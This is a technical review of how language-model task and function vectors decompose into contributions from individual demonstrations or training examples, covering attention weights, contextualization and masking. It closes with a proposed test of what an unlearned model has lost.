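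In the ambiguous task, the share of the two clear demonstrations rises from 46% to 77% when demonstrations can attend to one another, and the researchers attribute this rise to attention. But the fitted weights are not shares of attention, because attention weights are never negative. The fifth demonstration has a slightly negative fitted weight, and in an ambiguous capitalisation task its weight is −0.087. Example vectors that point in similar directions can partly substitute for one another, so a fit may give one too much weight and compensate with a low or negative weight on another.

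### Longer prompts

The researchers ran a preliminary check with 20 demonstrations on two tasks and two Gemma models. "Recovery" in the table is the rebuilt vector's injection accuracy divided by the original's.

| Model | Task | R-squared, intact | R-squared, blocked | Recovery, intact | Recovery, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b | Country–capital | 0.838 | 0.733 | 0.936 | 0.975 |
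| gemma-2-2b | Past tense, ambiguous | 0.756 | 0.899 | 0.884 | 0.923 |
| gemma-2-9b | Country–capital | 0.694 | 0.830 | 1.116 | 1.000 |
| gemma-2-9b | Past tense, ambiguous | 0.812 | 0.826 | 0.818 | 1.000 |

The fit is generally weaker than with three or five demonstrations. For country–capital in the intact gemma-2-9b, R-squared is 0.694, about the same as example vectors from the wrong prompts often reached in the main experiments. Yet this worst fit has the highest recovery, and the rebuilt vector works better than the original, probably because the weighted sum, like Jiang and colleagues' mean vector, leaves out peculiarities of the prompt that don't help with the task.

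Jiang and colleagues describe the effect of adding demonstrations with a different decomposition. They use the residual stream at the last token, mostly in a seven-billion-parameter coding model, for tasks such as giving the next letter or the first item of a list. Let $h(K)$ be the vector from one prompt with $K$ demonstrations, $\mu(K)$ the mean over many such prompts, and $\mu(\infty)$ the limit that this mean approaches as demonstrations are added. Then

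$$h(K) = \mu(\infty) + \underbrace{\mu(K) - \mu(\infty)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{h(K) - \mu(K)}_{\text{variance}} .$$

The bias is the difference between the average vector across prompts and the ideal vector, and the variance term is the difference between one prompt's vector and that average. The length of the bias and the squared length of the variance term both shrank roughly in proportion to $1/K$.

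Jiang and colleagues prove the same rates for a single layer of simplified attention, assuming that the demonstrations are independent draws from one distribution. As demonstrations are added, the layer's mean output moves in a straight line from its value without demonstrations towards the limit. For instance, if the last position gives equal weight to itself and to each of $K$ demonstrations, the starting value has a weight of $1/(K+1)$ in the mean output, which is a quarter with three demonstrations and a sixteenth with fifteen.

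This decomposition explains why the contributions of single demonstrations become harder to see in long prompts, but it does not assign a contribution to any particular demonstration. Real demonstrations are also less interchangeable than the proof assumes. Jiang and colleagues found that corrupting one demonstration did more damage when it appeared later in the prompt, and that correct demonstrations after it partly repaired the damage.

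If most of a task vector's effect comes from the part its examples share, weighting the examples equally should work fairly well. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran a model on each demonstration separately and took a plain average of the outputs of its attention and feed-forward parts at the last token, ignoring order. They then mixed this average into the model's activations on the test input, using four scaling factors per layer tuned on the same demonstrations. Over nine text classification datasets, Llama2-7b averaged 75.1% with this method, 76.4% with the demonstrations in the prompt, and 58.1% without them.

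One dataset narrows this gap. In classifying sentences as subjective or objective, the averaged vectors scored 73.8%, while ordinary demonstrations scored 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Without that dataset, the mean scores are about 75% for the averaged vectors and 79% for the demonstrations. Simply averaging the vectors thus keeps most of the benefit of the demonstrations, with some help from the tuned scaling factors.

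### Rules that no single demonstration shows

All ten tasks in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* are mappings that a model could have learned before it saw the prompt, and a single clear demonstration is often enough to identify them. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares such tasks with ones whose rule can be inferred only from several demonstrations. In one of these, the model labels a string 1 if it has more than five characters and 0 otherwise. The demonstration "cat is 0" fits many rules, so the model needs strings of different lengths to infer the threshold.

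Zheng and colleagues distinguish two places that hold task information. A local task vector is the residual stream at the answer token of one demonstration, such as "Beijing" in "China is Beijing". The global task vector is the residual stream just before the model's own answer, as in Hendel and colleagues' work. To test the local vectors, Zheng and colleagues copied them into a prompt with an equal number of other demonstrations, whose answers were random. They copied the global vector into a prompt with no demonstrations.

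For capitals, both local and global vectors worked in LLaMA-7B. Accuracy was 86% with ordinary demonstrations, 83% with the global vector from a single prompt and 80% with local vectors. Local vectors worked best in layers 6 to 10 and the global vector in layers 12 to 15, which suggests that the local information converges on the last token as it moves up through the model. For strings of random characters, where guessing gives 50%, accuracy was 80% with demonstrations, 55% with the global vector and 65% with local vectors. Local vectors therefore gave half of the improvement over guessing that demonstrations did.

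Erasing answer tokens produced a similar contrast. For capitals, accuracy held up until every answer token was erased, so each demonstration apparently carried much the same information. In the string task, accuracy fell gradually with each erasure, as expected if each demonstration supplied a different piece of the rule. A weighted sum of example vectors is much less likely to work for such tasks, because none of those vectors contains the threshold.

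Zheng and colleagues also averaged the local vectors of a prompt across positions, and the result does not fit this account well. If local vectors for capitals become alike, averaging them should do little harm, but accuracy fell to zero on all five tasks of this kind in LLaMA-7B. On a simpler version of the string task, the average did as well as the separate vectors, at 66%. The state at an answer token may also represent the answer word itself, so an average of "Beijing" and "Tokyo" could be useless even though an average of "0" and "1" works. Whatever the reason, the additive pattern found in the outputs of selected heads at the last token does not carry over to the residual stream at the demonstrations.

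### Recognising a task and learning it

A task vector can also be split by function. Earlier research divides in-context learning into task recognition, in which a model identifies the task and uses what it has already learned, and task learning, in which it learns from the demonstrations how inputs map to labels. In *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026) looked for both in a single vector. They define a task vector as the average change in the residual stream at the last token when a demonstration set or an instruction precedes the test input.

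They define the parts by the labels the model can choose from. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activation by a vector for that token. Let $w_+$ and $w_-$ be these vectors for "positive" and "negative" in a sentiment task. The decomposition is

$$v = \alpha_0\,(w_+ + w_-) + \beta_0\,(w_+ - w_-) + r .$$

The first term represents recognition and should favour both labels over all other words. The second represents learning and should favour one label over the other. Horiba and colleagues choose the coefficients $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ with a least-squares fit that gives more weight to errors that would change the label probabilities. The sum is exact only because the remainder $r$ is defined as everything left over, so its exactness is not evidence that the parts are meaningful.

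The evidence comes from adding each part to the model separately on two binary tasks. The recognition part changed the model's preference for the labels over other words but barely affected its choice between them. The learning part changed the choice between labels but also affected the preference for labels over other words. Adding more of the recognition part did not always strengthen its effect.

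Horiba and colleagues then searched for better multiples of the two parts while keeping the remainder fixed. On new test examples for two Llama models, accuracy rose in all 16 combinations of model, dataset and prompt type. For sentiment in Llama 3.2 1B, it rose from 11.2% to 79.6% with the vector from an instruction, but only from 80.4% to 82.8% with the vector from demonstrations. Splitting vectors along random directions and tuning those parts often improved accuracy too. The split by function had a clear advantage over random directions for instructions, but a small one for demonstrations. These results give the split by function some support, but it is one of several useful divisions and gives no information about single demonstrations.

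### Training examples in a weight-difference vector

Weight-difference vectors, which hold fine-tuned weights minus original weights, can also be split by example. The examples here are the texts used in fine-tuning, not demonstrations in a prompt. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model by stochastic gradient descent, using one example $z_t$ at each step and a step size (learning rate) $\eta$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(z_t;\theta_t)$$

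Here $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. When all $T$ steps are added together, the intermediate weights cancel:

$$\theta_T - \theta_0 = -\eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla \ell(z_t;\theta_t)$$

One example's share of the task vector is the sum of the terms for the training steps that used it. When a batch has several examples, the step uses the average of their gradients, which can be split into one term per example. This sum is exact and needs no estimated weights, unlike the fit for function vectors.

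Each example's share of the task vector is independent of training order only if the developer takes a single gradient step on all $n$ examples at once. The task vector is then the negative gradient at the original weights times the step size $\eta$ (Zhou, Solombrino et al., 2025, *On Task Vectors and Gradients*), and each example contributes $-\frac{\eta}{n}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_0)$. After that first step, every gradient depends on weights that earlier examples have changed, so training on batch A and then batch B leads to different weights from training on B and then A (*The Order Is The Message*, 2026).

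An example's contribution can depend on the order of training, even in a model with a single weight. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and the step size is 0.5. Example A has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$, which pulls the weight towards 1, and example B has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta+1)^2$, which pulls it towards −1. If A comes first, it moves the weight by +0.5, and B then moves it by −0.75, to −0.25. If B comes first, it moves the weight by −0.5, and A then moves it by +0.75, to +0.25. A therefore contributes +0.5 when it comes first and +0.75 when it comes second.

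In general, a second-order expansion gives the gap between the two final results as

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B),$$

where $g$ is an example's gradient at the starting weights and $H$ is its Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The gap depends on the square of the step size, so it is small for a few small steps and can build up over many.

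An example's share also differs from the effect of leaving the example out. Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, describe amnesiac unlearning, in which the developer logs every update and later reverses those that involved the unwanted example. In the case above with A first, reversing A's update of +0.5 takes the final weight from −0.25 to −0.75, but training on B alone would have given −0.5. A had moved the weight away from B's target, which made B's step larger, and reversing A's update does not correct for that.

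The effect of leaving out an example at step $s$ has to account for all later steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, start from a known approximation, which for the final weights $\theta'_T$ without that example reads

$$\theta'_T - \theta_T \approx \eta \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta H_t)\right] \nabla \ell(z_s;\theta_s) .$$

For A and B, this is $0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) \times (-1) = -0.25$, which correctly takes the weight from −0.25 to −0.5. The product has one factor for every later step, so an example's effect depends on when it appears in training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, 2024) reports that examples from early and late in training influence the final model most, and that standard influence estimates miss this because they assume that order doesn't matter.

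When fine-tuning is short, cruder estimates may be good enough. Thudi and colleagues estimate an example's contribution from its gradient at the initial weights alone, and their analysis links the error to how far the weights move in training. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on image datasets, the gradient from each of the first five passes through the data had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the gradient from the first pass. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), by Ilharco and colleagues, likewise shows that the weight-difference vector quickly settles into its final direction during fine-tuning.

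Most language models are trained with a different algorithm, AdamW, which rescales each weight's update using running averages of past gradients. The total change is still the sum of the updates, but an update no longer divides into separate terms for each example. Deng and colleagues measured how much this matters by leaving single examples out of a training step, rerunning the rest of the training, and comparing the true effects with the estimates. For Llama 3.2-1B at the lowest learning rate they tried, the rank correlation was 0.33 for the standard formula and 0.67 for one they derived for AdamW. At the highest learning rate, both formulas ranked the examples poorly, with correlations of 0.16 and 0.28.

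## Which assumptions about attention and the prompt must hold?

The exact split of a head's output treats the attention weights as fixed, but these weights, like the keys and values, depend on the whole prompt. Interpreting the split as independent contributions therefore requires five assumptions. Different prompts for a task must produce similar weights. Demonstrations must not alter one another. The test input must not affect which demonstrations matter. Blocking attention must leave the remaining keys and values meaningful. Finally, the last token must be the right place to measure.

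For simple word mappings, the attention weights are fairly stable and the test input usually matters little, but the demonstrations affect one another, sometimes enough to change the result. None of the experiments below used models that had gone through unlearning, which may break the assumptions in other ways.

### Removing one demonstration

Suppose a head at the last token attends to three demonstrations and the test input. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat each as a single token whose value is one number. The softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of these exponentials.

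| | Exponential of score | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Weight without 1st | Weight × value without 1st |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st demonstration | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| 2nd demonstration | 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3rd demonstration | 1 | 0.125 | 8 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Test input | 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 1 | | 3 | 1 | 4 |

With the weights held fixed, each demonstration contributes 1 to an output of 3. Taking out the first demonstration halves the total of the exponentials, so the other weights double and the output rises to 4. The first demonstration thus has a share of +1 in the sum, yet its presence lowers the output by 1. In general, if a demonstration has weight $A$ and value $m$ in a head with output $u$, its presence changes the output by

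$$u - \frac{u - Am}{1-A} = \frac{A}{1-A}\,(m-u).$$

The sign depends on whether the demonstration's value lies above or below the head's output, which in turn depends on all the other demonstrations.

Example vectors behave differently again because each combines one demonstration with the test input. Here their values are 1.6, 2.67 and 4, and weights of 5/8, 3/8 and 2/8 reproduce the output of 3 exactly. These weights depend on the scores, so a prompt with different scores needs different weights. They sum to 1.25 because they compensate for the test input diluting every example vector. This dilution may also partly explain why the fitted weights in the previous section sum to about 1.13.

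### Are the weights stable across prompts?

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* cites the softmax as the reason its good fit with shared weights is not trivial. Its attention measurements suggest that shared weights work on ordinary tasks because attention there depends mainly on position. For ten country–capital demonstrations in gemma-2-2b, the average position, weighted by attention received, was 5.44, compared with 5.5 for perfectly even attention. With attention between demonstrations blocked, the average was 5.98, a mild preference for later demonstrations.

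Ambiguous prompts are a harder case, but the design of the experiment made them easier to handle. In the published fits with five demonstrations, the clear demonstrations always came second and fourth, so a weight for each position could also serve as a weight for each kind of demonstration. If the clear demonstrations had come at random positions, no single set of position weights could have favoured them.

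The fitted weights change once demonstrations can attend to one another, both in the two tasks tabulated in the previous section and in others. When the model maps athletes to their sports, for instance, the second demonstration's weight rises from 0.170 to 0.407. Weights fitted in one setting therefore cannot be used in another. Two rows of the published weights, for different tasks and settings, are identical to four decimals, which is probably a copying error.

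Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, tested a much stronger form of stability. For each head, they measured the average attention $W_{st}$ that token $s$ gives to token $t$ in ordinary web text whenever $t$ is present. They then predicted the attention in a new prompt by rescaling these averages to sum to one:

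$$\hat a_{st} = \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t'} W_{st'}}$$

They also ran the model with each token's value replaced, in every head, by its average over the web text. The loss of Gemma-2-2B rose by 18.02 on prompts with five demonstrations, compared with 2.36 on ordinary text. A rise of 18.02 divides the probability of the right answer by about 67 million.

This result rules out fixed attention between pairs of words, but it gives little evidence about fixed weights for positions in a template, because the substitutes ignore word order. Word order matters a lot here, since shuffling the tokens of the same prompts raised the intact model's loss by 6.33. Adler and colleagues also found that the difference between a head's real output and its predicted output can serve as a function vector, which means the averages leave out much of the task information.

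### Do demonstrations alter one another?

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced how information moves between positions in the Gemma 2 models. To cut a connection from one position to another, they replaced its keys and values in every layer and head at once with ones computed from a prompt of random words. One version kept only the connections from each demonstration's input to its output, from the outputs to the last token, and from the test input to the last token. If demonstrations contributed independently, this version should have worked about as well as the full model. The table gives percentage accuracies with ten demonstrations.

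| Task | 2B, full | 2B, demonstrations isolated | 27B, full | 27B, demonstrations isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | 100 | 96 | 100 | 99 |
| Present to past tense | 99 | 93 | 100 | 88 |
| Person to sport | 91 | 80 | 97 | 86 |
| Country to capital | 88 | 41 | 89 | 80 |
| Capitalising a word | 99 | 55 | 100 | 34 |

Isolation also cuts the connections through the separators between words, and cutting these alone lowers the 2B model's score by up to eight points. The drops for capitals and capitalisation are much larger. Dependence on contextualization does not change consistently with model size, since the largest model depends on it less for capitals and more for capitalisation.

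Demonstrations mostly pass general information to one another. In the country–capital task, Bakalova and colleagues replaced the information flowing between demonstrations with information from other prompts. Accuracy fell significantly only when the substitute words were no longer countries or capitals. A later demonstration apparently receives the information that the answers are capitals, but not that an earlier one was Tokyo.

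Contextualization matters more when demonstrations are ambiguous. Bakalova and colleagues built past-tense prompts in which seven of the ten demonstrations were ambiguous pairs such as "put → put". The full 2B model answered 95% correctly, but accuracy fell to 56% when the demonstrations were isolated. A wider set of connections, including some through the separators, raised accuracy to 90%.

Starting from that 90%, they replaced what the last token received from one kind of demonstration at a time. Accuracy did not change when the values for the ambiguous demonstrations were taken from an entirely ambiguous prompt, but it fell to 46% when the values for the clear demonstrations were taken from an entirely clear prompt, even though every replacement came from a valid example of the task. A pair such as "make → made" therefore contributes something different when it appears among ambiguous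 pairs, which is direct evidence against assuming that a demonstration's contribution is independent of the rest of the prompt.

### Changed attention or changed content?

Bakalova and colleagues replaced keys and values together in that experiment, so the loss could have come from either. New keys would change how much attention each demonstration gets but not its content, while new values would change the content and with it the example vectors.

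*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* shows that contextualization, in which demonstrations attend to one another, substantially redirects attention. In one past-tense task, three of the ten demonstrations were clear. When demonstrations could not attend to one another, the function-vector heads of gemma-2-2b gave the clear ones 32% of the attention that went to demonstrations, close to the 30% expected with no preference. In the intact model, the clear ones received 61%. In other tasks, clear demonstrations attracted extra attention even without contextualization.

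To separate the two effects, the researchers extracted function vectors under four conditions. They took the queries and keys from either the intact model or the model with demonstrations isolated, and did the same for the values. Let $F(a,b)$ be the injection accuracy, where $a$ is 1 if the queries and keys come from the intact model and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the same for the values. The share of the improvement due to queries and keys is

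$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac12\big[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\big],$$

and the share $\phi_V$ follows by swapping the roles. This is a Shapley split, which averages the effect of adding a factor first and adding it second. Suppose, for instance, that the accuracies were $F(0,0)=0.40$, $F(1,0)=0.70$, $F(0,1)=0.45$ and $F(1,1)=0.80$. Then queries and keys get $\frac12(0.30+0.35)=0.325$, values get $\frac12(0.05+0.10)=0.075$, and together they make up the whole gain of 0.40. The two factors raise accuracy by 0.05 more together than their separate effects would suggest, and the split gives each of them half of that extra gain.

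The experiment covered six models, ten tasks, three prompt lengths and, for ambiguous tasks, two arrangements of the demonstrations. The researchers counted a pathway as active if its share was at least 0.05.

| Active pathway | Ambiguous settings | Ordinary settings |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys only | 93 | 25 |
| Values only | 3 | 5 |
| Both | 53 | 12 |
| Neither | 31 | 48 |
| Total | 180 | 90 |

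Queries and keys were active in 146 of the 180 ambiguous settings, and values in 56. In 48 of the 90 ordinary settings, neither queries and keys nor values reached the threshold. Those 48 include any settings where contextualization did harm. The balance varies by model. Values were active in 22 of 30 ambiguous settings for gemma-2-9b, but in only one of 30 for the eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

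Where contextualization acts through attention, the weighted sum keeps its form and only the weights change. But contextualization also changes the values being summed. With the attention pattern fixed, function vectors built from contextualized and isolated values had cosine similarities between about 0.75 and 0.98, so the angle between them reached about 41 degrees. On ordinary tasks, the similarity fell as prompts grew longer. An example vector from a long prompt is therefore specific to its position in that prompt, and the same demonstration would contribute a different vector elsewhere.

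### Does the test input choose the demonstrations?

Many theoretical models of in-context learning give most weight to demonstrations that resemble the test input. In the simplified transformer that Dong and colleagues analysed, for example, the prediction for a test input $x$ is proportional to $\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$, so each label $y_i$ is weighted by the similarity between $x_i$ and $x$. If real models worked this way, the weights would change with every test input, and the prediction for Spain might depend more on "Portugal → Lisbon" than on "Japan → Tokyo".

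For the five tasks in the table of Gemma 2 results, the evidence is against the model relying on matches between the test input and particular demonstrations. Bakalova and colleagues swapped in queries for the last token, or the keys they are compared with, from other prompts for the same task. This should have removed any such match, but accuracy changed by at most four percentage points. They note that earlier work on text classification found the strongest information flow from demonstrations similar to the test text, so the result may not extend to such tasks.

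*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* used a harsher test, which computed the last token's query from a corrupted prompt and inserted it into the run on the original prompt. The corrupted prompt either kept the test input but took its demonstrations from an unrelated task, or changed only the test input.

On most ambiguous tasks, the two corruptions had different effects. A query from a prompt with the wrong test input usually reduced the total attention on demonstrations. When the query came from a prompt with the wrong demonstrations, attention moved from clear demonstrations to ambiguous ones, and injection accuracy fell much more. The demonstrations therefore largely determine which of them the last token attends to.

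Capitalisation was the only task where a wrong test input did more damage than corrupted demonstrations, both to the preference for clear demonstrations and to accuracy. This is plausibly because the test word's form helps to identify the task. A lower-case word matches the clear case "indigo → Indigo", where something has to change, better than it matches "Jupiter → Jupiter". The exception also answers the objection that corrupting the demonstrations does more harm in the other tasks simply because it changes more words.

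Ordinary tasks showed no common pattern. The past-tense task depended more on the demonstrations, while the country–capital task depended more on the test input. The country–capital result seems to conflict with Bakalova and colleagues' finding, but they always substituted a query from another valid prompt. Probably the test input must be a country, but which country matters little. In a further exploratory experiment, queries from prompts with a different rule, such as copying the input or reversing the mapping, often gave injection accuracy within a few points of the original, which is consistent with this explanation.

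### A theorem about clear demonstrations

An appendix to *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* proves, for a very small model, that attention should favour clear demonstrations. There are two possible tasks, $A$ and $B$, and each assigns +1 or −1 to every input. A demonstration is ambiguous if both tasks give the same answer for it. The model turns each demonstration into a vector $g(x_i,y_i)$, averages these vectors using softmax attention weights $a_i$, and computes its answer for the test input $x$ as

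$$h\Big(x,\; \sum_i a_i\, g(x_i,y_i)\Big).$$

Training minimises the mean squared error plus the penalties $\tau M^2$ and $\eta L$. Here $M$ is the length of the longest vector $g$ can produce, and $L$ is the maximum rate at which $h$ can change with the averaged vector. By Theorem M.1 in the paper, in every optimal solution that does better than chance, the vector of a clear demonstration depends only on the task, and ambiguous demonstrations in a mixed prompt get less attention than clear ones.

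The proof begins with the cost of telling the tasks apart. No averaged vector is longer than $M$, so the vectors for the two tasks are at most $2M$ apart, and the answers can differ by at most $2LM$. On test inputs where the tasks disagree, the right answers are 2 apart. If $\delta$ is the probability of such a test input, the training objective cannot fall below

$$\delta\,\max(0,\,1-LM)^2 + \tau M^2 + \eta L .$$

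A model reaches this bound only if it uses all of the available distance. This requires every prompt for task $A$ with at least one clear demonstration to produce the same vector $u$, of length $M$, and every such prompt for $B$ to produce $-u$. It also requires $h$ to be linear between these two points.

If a prompt has only one demonstration, that demonstration gets all the attention, so a clear demonstration of $A$ must have the vector $u$. A single ambiguous demonstration leaves both tasks equally likely, so the best answer is halfway between the two tasks' answers, and the demonstration's vector can be neither $u$ nor $-u$. In a prompt that mixes clear demonstrations of $A$ with ambiguous ones, the attention-weighted average must still be exactly $u$, so the ambiguous demonstrations must get no attention. For example, if $u = 1$ and an ambiguous demonstration has the vector 0, equal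 attention to one clear and one ambiguous demonstration would give an average of 0.5.

The theorem gives a reason for selective attention, but its model differs greatly from a real language model. It has one layer and one attention head, uses arbitrary functions in place of feed-forward networks, and allows infinite attention scores. It also processes each demonstration separately, which rules out contextualization. In the past-tense task above, contextualization accounted for nearly all of the preference for clear demonstrations, and ambiguous ones still received 39% of the attention. The theorem also describes the best possible solution, which training may not find.

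The theorem has another consequence for splitting task vectors. If all clear demonstrations have the same vector $u$, any division of attention among them gives the same output, so the difference between fitted weights of 0.36 for one and 0.19 for another may not be important.

### What masking removes

The method used to cut attention when isolating a demonstration can change the result. In the numerical example, suppose the last token may attend only to the third demonstration and the test input. If the software removes the other scores before the softmax, the two remaining weights rise to 0.5 each and the output is 4. If it sets the other weights to zero after the softmax, the remaining weights stay at 0.125 each and the output is 1. For one head, these outputs differ only in length. A function vector sums the outputs of 20 or more heads, and the rescaling differs from head to head, so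 the direction of the sum can also change. The description of the mask in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* fits either procedure.

Cutting attention also puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training. Accuracy may then drop because the blocked tokens held task information, or only because the later layers received unusual input. Replacing keys and values with ones from a random-word prompt, as Bakalova and colleagues did, reduces this problem because that prompt has the same layout as the original.

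Earlier researchers zeroed the attention through separators, the tokens between a demonstration's input and its output. Performance fell, and they inferred that these tokens relay information about the input. When Bakalova and colleagues instead used replacement for all connections through separators, accuracy on capitals fell only from 88% to 85%. The two groups used different separators, so the comparison is imperfect, but zeroing may have removed little more than the signs that the prompt followed a template.

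The first token of the prompt can cause a similar problem. Many heads give it surplus attention when they have little to add, a pattern known as an attention sink. A mask that blocks the first token along with the demonstrations forces such a head to attend to the remaining tokens instead. Replacement leaves the sink in place, because the first token has no earlier tokens to attend to and so has the same keys and values in every prompt.

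Masking evidently does not destroy the example vectors, or they could not rebuild the full function vector as well as they do. A low score is riskier to interpret, because the tester cannot tell whether it comes from damage by the mask or from a missing contribution.

### Other routes to the answer

Function-vector heads write to the last token, where the model predicts a one-word answer. But information from the demonstrations can also reach the last token through the test input. In the country–capital task, Bakalova and colleagues found that the inputs of the demonstrations influence the representation of the test input, which the last token then uses. Every example vector includes the test input, so in the intact model even the first demonstration's vector can contain information from later ones. Blocking attention between all parts of the prompt prevents this but changes the model more.

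When a model translates a whole sentence into French, it attends to the demonstrations again for each token it generates. The last token of the prompt is only the first position where this happens, and longer answers add more. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* gives this as a reason for restricting its study to short mappings.

Qiu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ICL-R*, measured the influence that demonstrations have on the test input itself. Their models are multimodal, meaning that they take images as well as text, so the figures may not carry over to text-only models. They compared a head's output at the tokens of the test input with and without demonstrations in the prompt. Let $A_0$ and $V_0$ be the attention weights and values among these tokens without demonstrations, and let $\Delta A$ and $\Delta V$ be the changes that demonstrations cause. Let $A_D$ and $V_D$ be the weights and values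 for the demonstration tokens. Multiplying out $(A_0+\Delta A)(V_0+\Delta V) + A_D V_D$ and subtracting $A_0V_0$ gives an exact split of the change in output:

$$\underbrace{\Delta A\,V_0}_{\text{rerouting}} + \underbrace{A_0\,\Delta V}_{\text{changed values}} + \underbrace{\Delta A\,\Delta V}_{\text{interaction}} + \underbrace{A_D V_D}_{\text{read from demonstrations}}$$

On 64 questions about images, each with eight demonstrations, rerouting averaged 29.2% of the total length of the four terms, changed values 25.7%, direct reading from demonstrations 25.1% and the interaction 20.0%. These percentages compare the lengths of vectors that partly cancel, so they are not shares of the final change. For example, terms of +5 and −4 would count as 56% and 44%, although they sum to 1. Here, changed values and the interaction cancel strongly, with a cosine of −0.73 between them.

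Some of the rerouting also comes from softmax normalization. Demonstrations took 29.9% of the attention on average, so the weights on the test input had to shrink by that much even if their relative proportions stayed the same. In that case $\Delta A$ would equal $-0.299\,A_0$, and the rerouting term would be nonzero although no test-input token had gained weight relative to another.

Changed values play a larger part here than in the Shapley split, but the two studies measured different things. The Shapley split concerns the injection accuracy of vectors from selected heads at the last token, while Qiu and colleagues measured the size of changes in all heads and at all tokens of the test input. They also found some evidence that the changed values affect behaviour. They trained small add-on modules to reproduce the effect of demonstrations without putting any in the prompt. On a benchmark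 of image questions that require outside knowledge, modules that adjusted only attention scored 56.9%, and those that also adjusted values scored 62.5%.

An exact sum over tokens assigns only the term $A_D V_D$ to the demonstrations. It assigns the other three terms to the test input, although the demonstrations cause them. If text-only models behave similarly, crediting each demonstration only with what it contributes to the last token directly through attention will miss a large part of its influence.

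## What would the decomposition show about an unlearned model?

No published study appears to have split an unlearned model's task vector into contributions from single demonstrations, so the test described here is an untested proposal. It combines published procedures, most of which researchers built for intact models or for facts.

To examine the model that could translate English into French and now fails every translation test, a tester compares its example vectors with the original model's, then moves vectors between the two models to find out which part of the capability is missing.

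### Comparing the vectors

The tester gives the original model $O$ and the unlearned model $U$ the same French translation prompts and follows the procedure in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*. This yields example vectors $v_i^O$ and $v_i^U$ for each demonstration, and one set of fitted weights for each model, $w_i^O$ and $w_i^U$.

The rebuilt function vectors can differ because the example vectors changed or because their weights did. An exact identity separates the two:

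$$\sum_i w_i^U v_i^U - \sum_i w_i^O v_i^O = \underbrace{\sum_i \tfrac{w_i^O + w_i^U}{2}\,(v_i^U - v_i^O)}_{\text{changed vectors}} + \underbrace{\sum_i (w_i^U - w_i^O)\,\tfrac{v_i^O + v_i^U}{2}}_{\text{changed weights}}$$

Suppose a prompt has one clear demonstration and one ambiguous one, and their example vectors measure 1.0 and 0.2 along the original task direction in both models. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the original model's rebuilt vector measures 0.84. If unlearning reverses the weights, the total falls to 0.36, and the entire drop comes from the second term.

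Most of an example vector is shared by all demonstrations of the task, so the tester should average over many prompts to get the shared part, subtract it, and compare the individual parts separately. The tester should also measure attention directly, because fitted weights can shift arbitrarily when example vectors are nearly parallel.

Ordinary prompts reveal little about attention. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* measures how evenly the function-vector heads spread their attention with the normalised entropy

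$$\hat H = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log n},$$

where $p_i$ is demonstration $i$'s share of the attention that goes to the $n$ demonstrations. The value is 1 for a perfectly even spread. It stayed above 0.95 on ordinary tasks, which leaves almost no preference for unlearning to disturb. On ambiguous tasks, contextualization lowered it by 0.08 to 0.15 on average as attention concentrated on the clear demonstrations. The prompts should therefore include ambiguous pairs such as "menu → menu". Moved attention is a realistic possibility, since *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning shifts a model's focus away from key words in the prompt, although that finding concerns knowledge and not tasks.

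To check whether a shift in attention causes the failure, the tester can reuse the four-way experiment that separated queries and keys from values, replacing the contextualized and isolated conditions with the original and unlearned models.

### Exchanging vectors between the models

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, write the division between recognising a task and carrying it out as

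$$P(y \mid p, x) = \int P(y \mid z, x)\,P(z \mid p, x)\,dz,$$

where $p$ is the set of demonstrations, $x$ the test input, $y$ the answer and $z$ ranges over possible tasks. The factor $P(z \mid p, x)$ describes recognition and $P(y \mid z, x)$ describes execution. A test of outputs measures only the combination. If a model must succeed at both, recognising the task 10% of the time and executing it 90% of the time gives the same score as the reverse.

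Injecting a function vector supplies task recognition from outside the model. Let $\mathrm{Acc}_M(v)$ be the injection accuracy of vector $v$ in model $M$. Injecting the original model's vector into the unlearned model, measured by $\mathrm{Acc}_U(v^O)$, tests whether the unlearned model can still carry out the task. Injecting the unlearned model's vector into the original, measured by $\mathrm{Acc}_O(v^U)$, tests whether the unlearned model still recognises the task.

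Vectors taken from one model can work in a related model. Davidson and colleagues extracted function vectors for instructions from models that had undergone post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, and used them to steer the base models. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) restored the original models' activations and components in unlearned versions of LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B to test whether the lost knowledge came back.

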